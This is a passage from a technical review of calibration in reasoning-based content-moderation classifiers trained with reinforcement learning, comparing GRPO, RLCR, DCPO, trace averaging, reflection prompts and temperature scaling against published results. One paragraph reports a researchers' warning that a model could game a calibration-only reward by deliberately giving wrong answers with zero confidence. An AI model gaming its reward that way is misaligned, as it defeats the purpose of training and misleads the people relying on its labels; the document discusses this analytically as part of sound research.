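|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
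| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO drove the model to state a probability of 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 hardly changed, so a team that looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. The ranking also got worse. The chance that a random "yes" question scored higher than a random "no" question fell from 0.82 to 0.75, because a category with a rate of 0.6 now got the same score as one with a rate of 0.95.

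To see how the division does this, suppose the true chance of a violation is 70%, and the model outputs 70% in half of its rollouts for a post and 90% in the other half. GRPO scores every rollout against the post's single label.

| Label of the post | Log score of "70%" | Log score of "90%" | Advantage of "90%", no division | Advantage of "90%", GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
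| No violation (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without the division, a forecast of "90%" gains a little reward when the post is a violation and loses a lot when it isn't, so on average training discourages it. The division makes the gain and the loss equally large, so only their frequency matters. Since violations are more common, training reinforces the 90% forecast even though it is worse.

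The model then outputs "90%" more often and eventually starts to output "99%". The log score for "99%" is 0.10 higher than for "90%" if the post is a violation and 2.30 lower if it isn't. In a group split evenly between the two, the average advantage of "99%" is −0.31 before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but the division again makes it +0.40. The drift continues until the model reaches the highest probability it can output.

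Bereket and Leskovec describe the same feedback in general terms. GRPO divides the contribution of each possible outcome by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome. When the stated probabilities are spread evenly over the range, the two standard deviations are equal and the advantages are nearly right. Once the model leans towards high probabilities, the scores vary much more when the post turns out to be harmless, so GRPO shrinks the penalty that should discourage even higher probabilities. In the example, the standard deviation for a harmless post is 4.4 times that for a harmful post when the answers are "70%" and "90%", and 24 times when they are "90%" and "99%".

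Bereket and Leskovec's derivation assumes large groups, but their gene experiment showed the effect with groups of four. They found the same distortion when they calculated the advantages for a Brier reward, though they didn't train a model with one. Their figure for the gene experiments may be exaggerated, because GRPO's validation score began to fall early and they deliberately evaluated a late checkpoint to see where training would end up. A team that stopped at the best validation score would probably get a less extreme model.

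The result concerns stated probabilities and doesn't explain the bimodal scores at Meta, where the model outputs only a label and the reward is mostly for that label. If 70% of the rollouts for a post end in "violation", the standard deviation of a label-only reward is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.46$ whichever label is correct. Dividing by it scales both outcomes equally, so GRPO trains the model towards the more likely label with or without the division. The label-only reward itself favours certainty, unlike a log score, which does so only after GRPO has distorted it.

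### Falling entropy

Reinforcement learning can also raise the probabilities of all the tokens a model writes, including those in its reasoning trace. Researchers usually measure this effect with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and near zero when one token gets almost all of it.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. Before training, correct answers generally had higher average token probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities for both and narrowed the gap, so they became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

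Jin and colleagues then added an entropy term to the objective, with a coefficient of −0.001, 0.001 or 0.002. A positive coefficient rewards the model for spreading probability across more tokens, and a negative one penalises it for doing so. The lower the coefficient, the further entropy fell and the more overconfident the model became. They describe only a potential correlation between entropy and overconfidence. Part of that correlation is true by definition, because a model with low entropy gives high probabilities to most of the tokens it writes. The shrinking gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is more informative, since low entropy alone doesn't require it.

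At least in mathematics, training seems able to improve accuracy without causing overconfidence. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a 2024 competition kept rising and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed.

The cause of the falling entropy is less clear. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average token probabilities approached 1 during GRPO training for both right and wrong answers, which they attribute to clipping. They argue that GRPO keeps raising the probabilities of tokens in successful rollouts until they reach the upper clipping limit, but stops lowering those in failed rollouts once they pass the lower limit. This is a weak argument for an upward bias, since the updates stop at a limit in both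 directions.

Experiments with different limits suggest a smaller role for clipping. Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented entropy from collapsing. But entropy also fell when they removed clipping, although less than with the usual limits, so something else must contribute. They trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more probable. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping made no difference to stated probabilities, even with limits as tight as 0.999 and 1.001.

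An entropy bonus would probably do little to reduce a moderation classifier's confidence in its label. The bonus is averaged over all the tokens in an output, so the label token contributes 0.4% of the average in a 250-token output. The model could get nearly all of the bonus by varying the wording of its traces while leaving the label's probability as extreme as before.

### SFT and GRPO on moderation data

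The most direct evidence about classifiers comes from Yaldiz and colleagues. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset and tested the models on the rest. To test them on unfamiliar data, they also used XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent. The last column shows their proposed remedy.

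| Test set | Model size | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Decision-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 88.6 / 8.7 |
| | 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 89.6 / 7.1 |
| | 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 | 80.0 / 15.5 |
| | 4B | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 87.6 / 8.9 |
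| | 8B | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

GRPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all six comparisons with the untrained model, but only by making the labels more accurate. After GRPO, the ECE is within 0.6 points of the error rate in every row, which suggests almost full confidence about every post.

The table also allows an estimate of how much confidence GRPO added. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, GRPO raised average confidence from between 97.9% and 99.1% to between 99.5% and 100%, closing most of the gap to 100%.

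Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where confidence had more room to rise. GRPO training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Across five tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. They still describe this as a loss of calibration, because positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (Under the formula they print, this measure could never exceed the ECE, so they probably divided by the number of answers in those bins alone.) Whether GRPO harms calibration thus depends partly on whether the measure improves when the model gets more answers right.

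SFT has a much lower ECE than GRPO in every row. This is only partial evidence about the objectives, because only the GRPO models reason before they answer. Reasoning can make scores extreme after SFT too, as it did in Apple's safety classifier. Separating the effect of the objective from that of reasoning would require comparing SFT and GRPO classifiers twice, once with reasoning in both and once with reasoning in neither.

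On OpenAI's dataset, GRPO's accuracy advantage over SFT was 4.1 points for the smallest model but only 0.7 for the largest. On XSTest, the largest SFT model was slightly more accurate than its GRPO counterpart. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its test-set performance, which somewhat inflates all the results, and differences of less than a point mean little.

### Training the decision token separately

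Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore can't repair calibration, since almost none of the sampled rollouts contain a decision token with moderate confidence. Their remedy changes the token's probability directly:

1. They set the advantage of the decision token to zero, which takes it out of the GRPO loss. The tokens of the trace still get their usual advantages.
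2. If the label in a rollout is right, a cross-entropy loss trains the decision token towards a probability of 1.
3. If the label is wrong, the loss trains the token towards an even split between the options, which is 0.5 each in a binary task.

This extra loss is multiplied by 0.001 before being added to the GRPO loss. The target for wrong labels is an even split because a lower target could make the model output the opposite label. The trace would then support "violation" while the label was "no violation", and the reward for the rollout would no longer match its reasoning.

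The remedy reduced ECE by 3.3 to 7.1 points compared with GRPO in all six rows of the table, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But SFT is still better calibrated in five of the six rows. The exception is the largest model on XSTest, where the remedy has an ECE of 6.4 and SFT has 6.8.

The choice of targets may explain part of the remaining gap. Suppose a classifier labels ten similar posts as violations after similar traces, and six of the labels are right. The loss trains six of the tokens towards 1 and four towards 0.5. Cross-entropy is lowest at the average target, which is $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.8$, but a calibrated classifier would report 0.6. In a binary task, if a label is right with probability $p$, the score that minimizes this loss is $(1+p)/2$, so even perfect training leaves half the overconfidence of a classifier that always reports 1.

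The measured results fit this. If GRPO's ECE is about equal to the error rate, the new loss could at best lower the ECE to about half the error rate. In all six rows, the ECE lies between half the error rate and the full error rate. For example, the smallest model on OpenAI's dataset has an error rate of 11.4%, half of which is 5.7%, and an ECE of 8.7%.

Training wrong tokens towards the reference label would remove this bias, because the loss would then be the ordinary log score, whose optimum is $p$. A model that learned it well would flip a label only when the trace pointed to the less likely answer. Yaldiz and colleagues didn't test this version, and it would bring back the conflict between trace and label that they wanted to avoid.

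### Rewarding a stated confidence

Other researchers have the model write down its confidence and reward it for the accuracy of that number, rather than adjusting the probabilities of the answer tokens. The experiments below use factual questions, mathematics, code or long factual texts, and none is about moderation.

The best-known method is RLCR, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

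$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0.6, the figures are 0.84 and −0.36.

If the answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability of being correct. For a post with a 60% chance of being a violation, answering "violation" with a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while answering "no violation" with a confidence of 0.4 gives 0.16.

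The training objective must reward correctness as well as calibration. According to Damani and colleagues, *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards only calibration, using a log score clipped to limit the penalty for any one answer. They warn that a capable model could exploit such a reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. A binary classifier could do this just as easily. With only the Brier term, labelling a blatant violation "no violation" with a confidence of 0.01 earns exactly as much as labelling it "violation" with 0.99.

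Damani and colleagues also show that adding a correctness reward isn't enough if the calibration term is an unclipped log score. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The problem matters less in binary classification, where the only other label still has a 40% chance of being right and would earn −0.27 on average. But a model could still avoid the negative reward by outputting neither label, so a moderation team would need to penalize broken formats.

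Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain.

| Measure | Untrained | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
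| Six other datasets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets, ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, the model was wrong on 37% of the questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been close to 1 on almost every question, like the probabilities of the decision tokens in moderation. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but only halved it on the other datasets. A moderation team might find that stated confidence is reliable on familiar posts but less reliable on new kinds of violation.

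Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Skipping the analysis would suit a classifier that has to be fast.

A better-calibrated confidence score isn't necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but it separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (0.72 compared with 0.69, where 0.5 is chance). On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence did better (0.68 compared with 0.60). None of these studies reports recall at a strict limit on false alarms, which matters more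 to many moderation teams than ECE.

A second group, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), got a similar result with RLCR's reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. The reward works out to $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. After training, a system that used the marker to decide when to look up more information caught 88.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before.

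Such a marker could send posts to human reviewers, but these rewards would hardly work for a binary label. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $7p - 2$ without it, so using the marker gives a higher average reward only when $p$ is below 57%. A classifier that picks the likelier of two labels is always at least 50% sure, so it would flag only posts where its confidence is between 50% and 57%. To make it flag every post where its confidence is below 80%, an unmarked mistake would have to carry a penalty of 6.

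### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR adds a correctness term and a calibration term into one reward, and GRPO applies the advantage computed from it to every token in the rollout. Suppose all rollouts for a post have the right label, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.4. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.64, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the whole trace less likely in the rollouts with a confidence of 0.4, although only the stated confidence was poor.

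Ma and colleagues avoid this with a method called DCPO, which calculates separate advantages for two parts of the output. The advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends on whether the answer is correct, and the advantage for the confidence tokens depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target. In the example, all the labels are right, so the reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage of zero and only the confidence tokens contribute to the update.

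They justify the separation by arguing that the two goals conflict. If more confident outputs are more often correct, training for accuracy also raises average confidence, while correcting overconfidence requires lowering it. But in their proof, they hold the model's accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce the calibration error. A more accurate model is also less overconfident at the same level of confidence, which is how GRPO lowered the ECE on moderation data. The conflict is therefore less general than they claim.

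Ma and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. Over the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and the ECE was 0.258. In the same experiments, RLCR reached 56.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.139, while plain GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy. They present this as evidence that RLCR trades accuracy for calibration, which Damani and colleagues hadn't found. But much of the difference could come from the prompt, because plain GRPO's accuracy also dropped to 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence.

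The target for the stated confidence combines the correctness of the answer (1 or 0) with the share of correct answers in its group of rollouts. The reward is the negative of the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target. If the target were only 1 or 0, the expected distance would be a straight line in the stated confidence, as with the label-only reward, so a model that is right 60% of the time and can't tell which answers are right would do best to state 100%. If the target were only the group's share, the model would do best to state about 60%.

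In mathematics, this flaw did little harm. The ECE was 0.138 with only the individual results as targets and 0.209 with only the group's share. One can often tell from a finished solution whether it is right, so there may be few cases with a true chance near 60%. A moderation queue probably has more such cases, because reviewers disagree about borderline posts. RLCR's squared distance would be safer there, and one could also use it with separate advantages.

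Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, also train calibration and accuracy in separate stages. Their model writes factual texts as lists of claims, each with a confidence. They first calibrate it on pairs of outputs that make the same claims, where a larger model has corrected the confidences in one output. They then use GRPO to make the claims more accurate, leaving the confidence tokens out of the update.

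They argue that a joint reward would push the model to state high confidence for everything as it becomes more accurate. With a Brier reward, that is the best strategy only if nearly all the claims are true, so the objection can only be about how the model changes during training. Their stronger argument is that rollouts of a long text differ in what they claim, and the resulting noise in the reward can obscure the part that depends on calibration. A classifier that gives one label per post has much less of this noise.

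On biographies, the calibration stage reduced the ECE from 0.438 to 0.195. The GRPO stage then raised accuracy from 64.7% to 65.9% and left the ECE nearly unchanged at 0.189, so leaving out the confidence tokens seems to have preserved the calibration. But the untrained model had an ECE of 0.124 on the same test, so the whole procedure made calibration worse there, although it made the claims much more accurate.

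## Averaging, reflection and recalibration when the classifier is used

A team that can't retrain its classifier can still change how it turns the model's output into a score. Sampling several reasoning traces, or having the model review its decision before giving the final label, can change how the classifier ranks posts. The usual formulas for correcting confidence change the scores but not the ranking.

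### Averaging several traces

The probability of a violation given the input alone is an average over every trace the model could write, and a random sample of traces gives an estimate of it. Liu and colleagues at Meta sample $N$ traces $r_1,\dots,r_N$ for an input $q$ and compute

$$\hat{P}(\text{violation} \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{violation} \mid r_i, q).$$

Averaging a post's violation scores over several traces is a form of Monte Carlo averaging, which means estimating an average from random draws. Suppose four traces for one post give scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, and four traces for another post all give 0.99. The averages are 0.745 and 0.99. With a single trace each, the two posts would probably have received nearly the same score, because three of the first post's four scores were also close to 0.99.

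The average must use the probability of the same label from every trace. Averaging each trace's confidence in its own label gives the first post $(0.99 + 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.98)/4 = 0.985$, which hides the disagreement. Welch and colleagues compared both kinds of measure on questions about images, with ten samples per question. When the models reasoned, scores based on the probability of each sample's own answer got worse at ranking answers, but the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer stayed reliable and often improved.

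When the individual scores are extreme, the Monte Carlo average is nearly the same as the share of votes. In the example, three votes out of four would give 0.75 instead of 0.745. A team without access to token probabilities can therefore get most of the benefit of averaging by counting labels.

How much averaging helps depends on which posts get different verdicts from different traces. In a hypothetical favourable case, a test set has 100 violations and 100 borderline harmless posts. Traces end in "violation" 95% of the time for the violations and 50% of the time for the harmless posts.

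| Traces per post | Votes needed to flag | Violations flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| 8 | 7 | 94 | 4 | 96% |

With one trace per post, voting can't reach 90% precision. With four traces it reaches that precision at 81% recall, and with eight at 94% recall. But if every trace for the 100 harmless posts had misread the same rule, all of those posts would get unanimous wrong votes, and sampling more traces wouldn't help.

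### A small gain on Meta's Task2

Liu and colleagues compared averaging at a temperature of 1.0 with a single trace from greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), which always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the gain in R@P90 on Task2.

| Traces per post | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over greedy decoding | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

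Liu and colleagues conclude that performance levels off after four traces. However, more than half of the gain appears with one trace, where there is nothing to average. Averaging adds about 0.02, and with eight traces it adds nothing. Eight traces should not do worse than five, so the drop from five to eight suggests that chance alone can move the result by 0.02, as much as the apparent benefit of averaging. The table has no uncertainty intervals.

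A gain this small also suggests that Task2 is unlike the favourable case above. Perhaps most of the false alarms come from posts for which nearly all traces agree. Liu and colleagues show that averaging moved some extreme scores towards the middle, so the traces for some posts must have disagreed, but this doesn't establish that the scores of the false alarms fell.

The best temperatures were between 0.7 and 1.0. At zero, all traces and scores are the same apart from small numerical differences. Above 1.0, parsing errors increased and performance fell. Traces are sampled with the model's own probabilities only at 1.0. At 0.7, the more likely traces come up too often, which usually makes the estimate more extreme than the average it is supposed to approximate.

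### The cost of each extra trace

Meta's paper doesn't report the cost per post. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on mathematics and similar tasks, points out that the number of tokens used in majority voting grows roughly in proportion to the number of traces. At 250 words per trace, four traces take 1,000 words per post and 32 take 8,000. If the traces have shrunk to 50 words, five of them use about as many words as one 250-word trace, although short traces may vary less.

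Sampling extra traces only for posts that the first trace flags would take less compute. If those are 2% of all posts, three extra traces for each would increase the total number of traces by 6%. The extra traces could correct some false alarms, but not catch violations that the first trace missed.

Another option is to get more information from a single trace. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this on mathematics questions by computing confidence from the token probabilities of the whole output instead of the answer alone. This gave a lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The geometric mean was often the best way to combine the probabilities. It drops further than the arithmetic mean when one token is improbable. For nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the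 geometric mean is 0.79.

This may not work for content moderation. A token can be improbable because the model is unsure whether a rule applies, or just because the sentence could be phrased in several ways. Reinforcement learning may also weaken the signal, since Jin and colleagues found that GRPO narrowed the gap in token probabilities between right and wrong answers.

### Voting before and after reinforcement learning

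A label-only reward pushes all rollouts for a post towards the same label, so training might remove the disagreement that makes averaging useful. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from Task2. They measured how often at least half of a model's rollouts for a post were correct, first after SFT and again after a further round of reinforcement learning.

| Model | 1 rollout | 32 rollouts | Gain from voting |
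|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

A single rollout from the model after reinforcement learning was more accurate than a vote of 32 rollouts from the model before it. For a team that has to label millions of posts, training once gains those five points with much less compute than voting on every post. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as response selection, meaning that training makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without necessarily making it better at the underlying task.

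The small gain after training fits the idea that most disagreement has gone, but the benefits and harms of voting could also be cancelling out. Voting overrules the minority of rollouts, which helps on posts that the model usually gets right and hurts on posts that it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model is right in 90% of its rollouts on 80% of the posts, and in 40% of its rollouts on the rest. A single rollout is right 80% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4$), and so is a majority vote over many rollouts, even though the rollouts disagree on every post. Averaging could still help such a classifier, because it would give less extreme scores to the posts that the model usually gets wrong.

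The measure also favours voting slightly, because it counts a 16–16 tie among 32 rollouts as correct. If the model is equally likely to give either answer on a post, a single rollout is right 50% of the time, but at least 16 of 32 are right 57% of the time. The tie rule raises the voting score more for a model that is undecided on many posts, so it may explain part of the five-point gain from voting before reinforcement learning.

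Liu and colleagues also compare the accuracy of the trained model's votes with the chance that at least one of the SFT model's rollouts is correct. The gap is much smaller than the corresponding gap for the SFT model alone, and they take this as a sign that training made the outputs more consistent. But because the comparison uses two different models, more accurate votes would narrow the gap even if the trained model's rollouts disagreed as much as before. The best-case measure is also easy to score highly on when labels are binary, since a model that guesses at random is almost certain to get the right label at least once in 32 tries.

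A more direct test would be to count the posts on which rollouts disagree and measure how much averaging improves R@P90, both before and after training. If averaging stops helping, raising the temperature might make the rollouts vary more, but Meta had parsing errors above 1.0, which leaves little room to raise it.

### Reflection before the last decision

Meta's other remedy needs only one trace. After its reasoning, the model fills in a record with three parts:

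1. a first decision, true or false;
2. several sub-labels, which answer narrower questions such as whether the content contains a web address;
3. a last decision, whose probability serves as the score.

Liu and colleagues call this reflection-aided prompting. On Task3, the same model had a PRAUC of 0.77 without reflection and 0.89 with it, and R@P90 rose from 0.05 to 0.59. The extra fields add only a few tokens to the output, so this would take far less compute than averaging if the gain is real.

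The improvement may be smaller than the jump in R@P90 suggests. Suppose a threshold flags 59 of 100 violations along with 7 harmless posts. The precision is 59/66, or 89.4%, which is below the required 90%. If one of the harmless posts drops below the threshold, the precision becomes 59/65, or 90.8%, and the recall of 59% counts. If precision was also just under 90% at most of the stricter thresholds, that one post could raise R@P90 from 5% to 59%. The rise in PRAUC is harder to explain this way, because PRAUC depends on the whole ranking. Liu and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for either measure.

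It also isn't clear what "without reflection" means. Liu and colleagues describe it as a different way of scoring the same model, and they plot the scores of the first decision against those of the last. The figure of 0.05 may therefore come from the first decision in the same output. In that case, training could explain much of the difference. If the accuracy reward checked only the last decision, training did little directly to make the first one accurate, and a poor score for the first decision would be weak evidence about the value of reflecting.

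If the figure instead comes from a separate prompt without the extra fields, the two prompts differ in more than reflection, because the sub-labels also show the model which facts matter under the rules. A prompt that asked for the sub-labels first and then for a single decision might perform just as well.

Either way, it is surprising that the last decision had less extreme scores than the first. In Meta's template, the trace already ends with a final decision before the record begins, so a model that copies its conclusion should be nearly certain of the record's first decision. It should be at least as certain of the last, because it can copy the first decision as well.

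The sub-labels might explain this. Suppose the trace concludes "violation" because an account links to a forbidden shop, but the model then answers "false" when asked whether the account contains a link. The last decision comes after this contradiction, and its probability may fall to 0.7. The score would then measure whether the conclusion and the recorded facts agree, and a low score could be a useful warning of a wrong label. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by deleting the sub-labels from finished outputs, then the first decision, and recalculating the probability of the last decision each time.

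Asking a model to review its answer doesn't reliably produce a good confidence score. Welch and colleagues asked their models whether the answer they had just given was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Reasoning had a mixed effect on this score.

### Combining scores with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues at Apple suggest running the classifier twice, once with reasoning and once without, and averaging the two scores with equal weight. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 79.2% with averaging, 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning.

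When the score after reasoning is nearly always close to 0 or 1, averaging it with the score without reasoning filters the posts and then ranks those that remain. A post that scores 0.99 after reasoning and 0.85 without it averages 0.92, while one that scores 0.99 and 0.40 averages about 0.70, so the score without reasoning sets the order among posts flagged after reasoning. A post that scores 0.01 after reasoning can't average much above 0.5, however high its other score is. Averaging should therefore help most when reasoning removes many false positives and misses few violations.

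Chegini and colleagues report that on the hallucination datasets the average consistently matched or beat the better of the two modes. Their safety results are more mixed. The table gives average recall at 1% FPR over the nine safety sets.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
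| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging the scores reversed most of the harm from reasoning, but it beat the score without reasoning by at most 1.3 points and trailed it for two models. At the default threshold, averaging was the most accurate option for three of the five models and came within about a point of the best for the other two. A team that needs both reasonable default labels and good recall under a strict limit could use averaging, but a team that cares only about the strict limit could leave out the reasoning and save compute.

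None of these models had been through reinforcement learning on the task. An RL-trained classifier might give poor scores without its usual reasoning trace, as happened with the document classifier that stopped following the answer format. Its developers would have to check the scores it gives without reasoning before using them to rank posts.

### Asking the model to be more certain

A further remedy from Apple changes only the prompt. Chegini and colleagues told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain, and tried thresholds from 60% to 99%. When the models reasoned before answering, a 90% threshold raised recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think.

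One plausible explanation is that the instruction moves the decision back into the trace. A model that finds weak evidence for a violation might normally conclude "unsafe" and then give that label a probability of 0.99. If the prompt requires strong evidence, the same weak evidence can lead the model to conclude "safe", and what would have been a false alarm gets a score near 0.

K2-Think's 55.0% is higher than the 49.4% it reached on ToxicChat without reasoning in Apple's main experiment, though the prompts differed. Across the safety sets as a whole, however, classifying without reasoning still gave better recall at the strict limit. The stated percentage shouldn't be taken literally, because nothing in the prompt makes 90% certainty correspond to being right nine times out of ten. A team therefore has to find the best level on validation data, as it would for a threshold.

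Using the model's stated confidence as the score is another way to avoid the decision token's extreme probabilities. On average, stated confidence gave lower recall at 1% FPR than the decision token. But when QwQ-32B reasoned, its stated confidence gave higher recall on three of the nine safety datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, recall was 29.0% with stated confidence and 6.7% with the decision token.

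The two scores also put the examples in a similar order. With reasoning, their rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The main weakness of stated confidence therefore seems to be its exact ties. Breaking ties with the token score or averaging stated confidence over several traces might help, but Chegini and colleagues didn't test either.

### Rescaling scores without changing their order

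Post-hoc calibration adjusts a finished classifier's scores so that they match its accuracy better. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score by a number $T$, which developers choose on labelled validation data. (It has nothing to do with the randomness of the traces.) For a binary score $s$, with log-odds $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, the new score is

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

With $T$ above 1, scores move towards 0.5. At $T = 2.6$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 and 0.95 becomes 0.76. Platt scaling replaces $z/T$ with $az + b$, so it can also shift all scores up or down.

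Both formulas keep the posts in the same order as long as $T$ and $a$ are positive. They therefore leave PRAUC, R@P90 and TPR at 1% FPR unchanged, apart from rounding, just as dividing all of classifier B's scores by ten does.

Temperature scaling only partly fixes Classifier A, the invented example that gave its highest score to a harmless post. Setting $T = 2.6$ lowers its average confidence from 97.4% to 80.8%, close to its accuracy of 80%, so the one-bin ECE falls to about 0.8 points. But the harmless post still has the highest score, 0.85, so R@P90 is still zero.

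Rescaling also can't separate labels that originally had the same confidence. If a classifier gives every label a confidence of 0.99 and is right 89% of the time, a suitable temperature lowers every confidence to 0.89 and brings the ECE to zero. But the confidences are still identical, so the team can't use them to choose which labels to send to human reviewers.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested such corrections on nine guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard. These models give the label first, without a reasoning trace, and several of them were still overconfident, with most of their confidences between 90% and 100%. Besides temperature scaling, the study tried two methods that need no labelled data:

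- Contextual calibration feeds the model an empty input, such as a single space, and divides its later probabilities by the ones it gives there.
- Batch calibration does something similar with the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled examples.

The table averages the ECE over the models, in percentage points.

| Task | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
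| User prompts, six models | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Chatbot responses, nine models | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

None of the methods came close to solving the problem. On responses, temperature scaling improved calibration for eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 points, but worsened it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model. Liu, Huang and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it helped five of the six models but made the sixth, WildGuard, worse by 9.7 points, enough to make the six models worse on average.

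This may be because WildGuard gives an empty input (a single space) a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration divides a prompt's probability of being unsafe by 0.005 and its probability of being safe by 0.995, then rescales the two so that they add up to one. A prompt with a 1% probability of being unsafe therefore ends up at 67%. The method treats the model's prediction on an empty input as bias, even though the model can be right to classify that input as safe.

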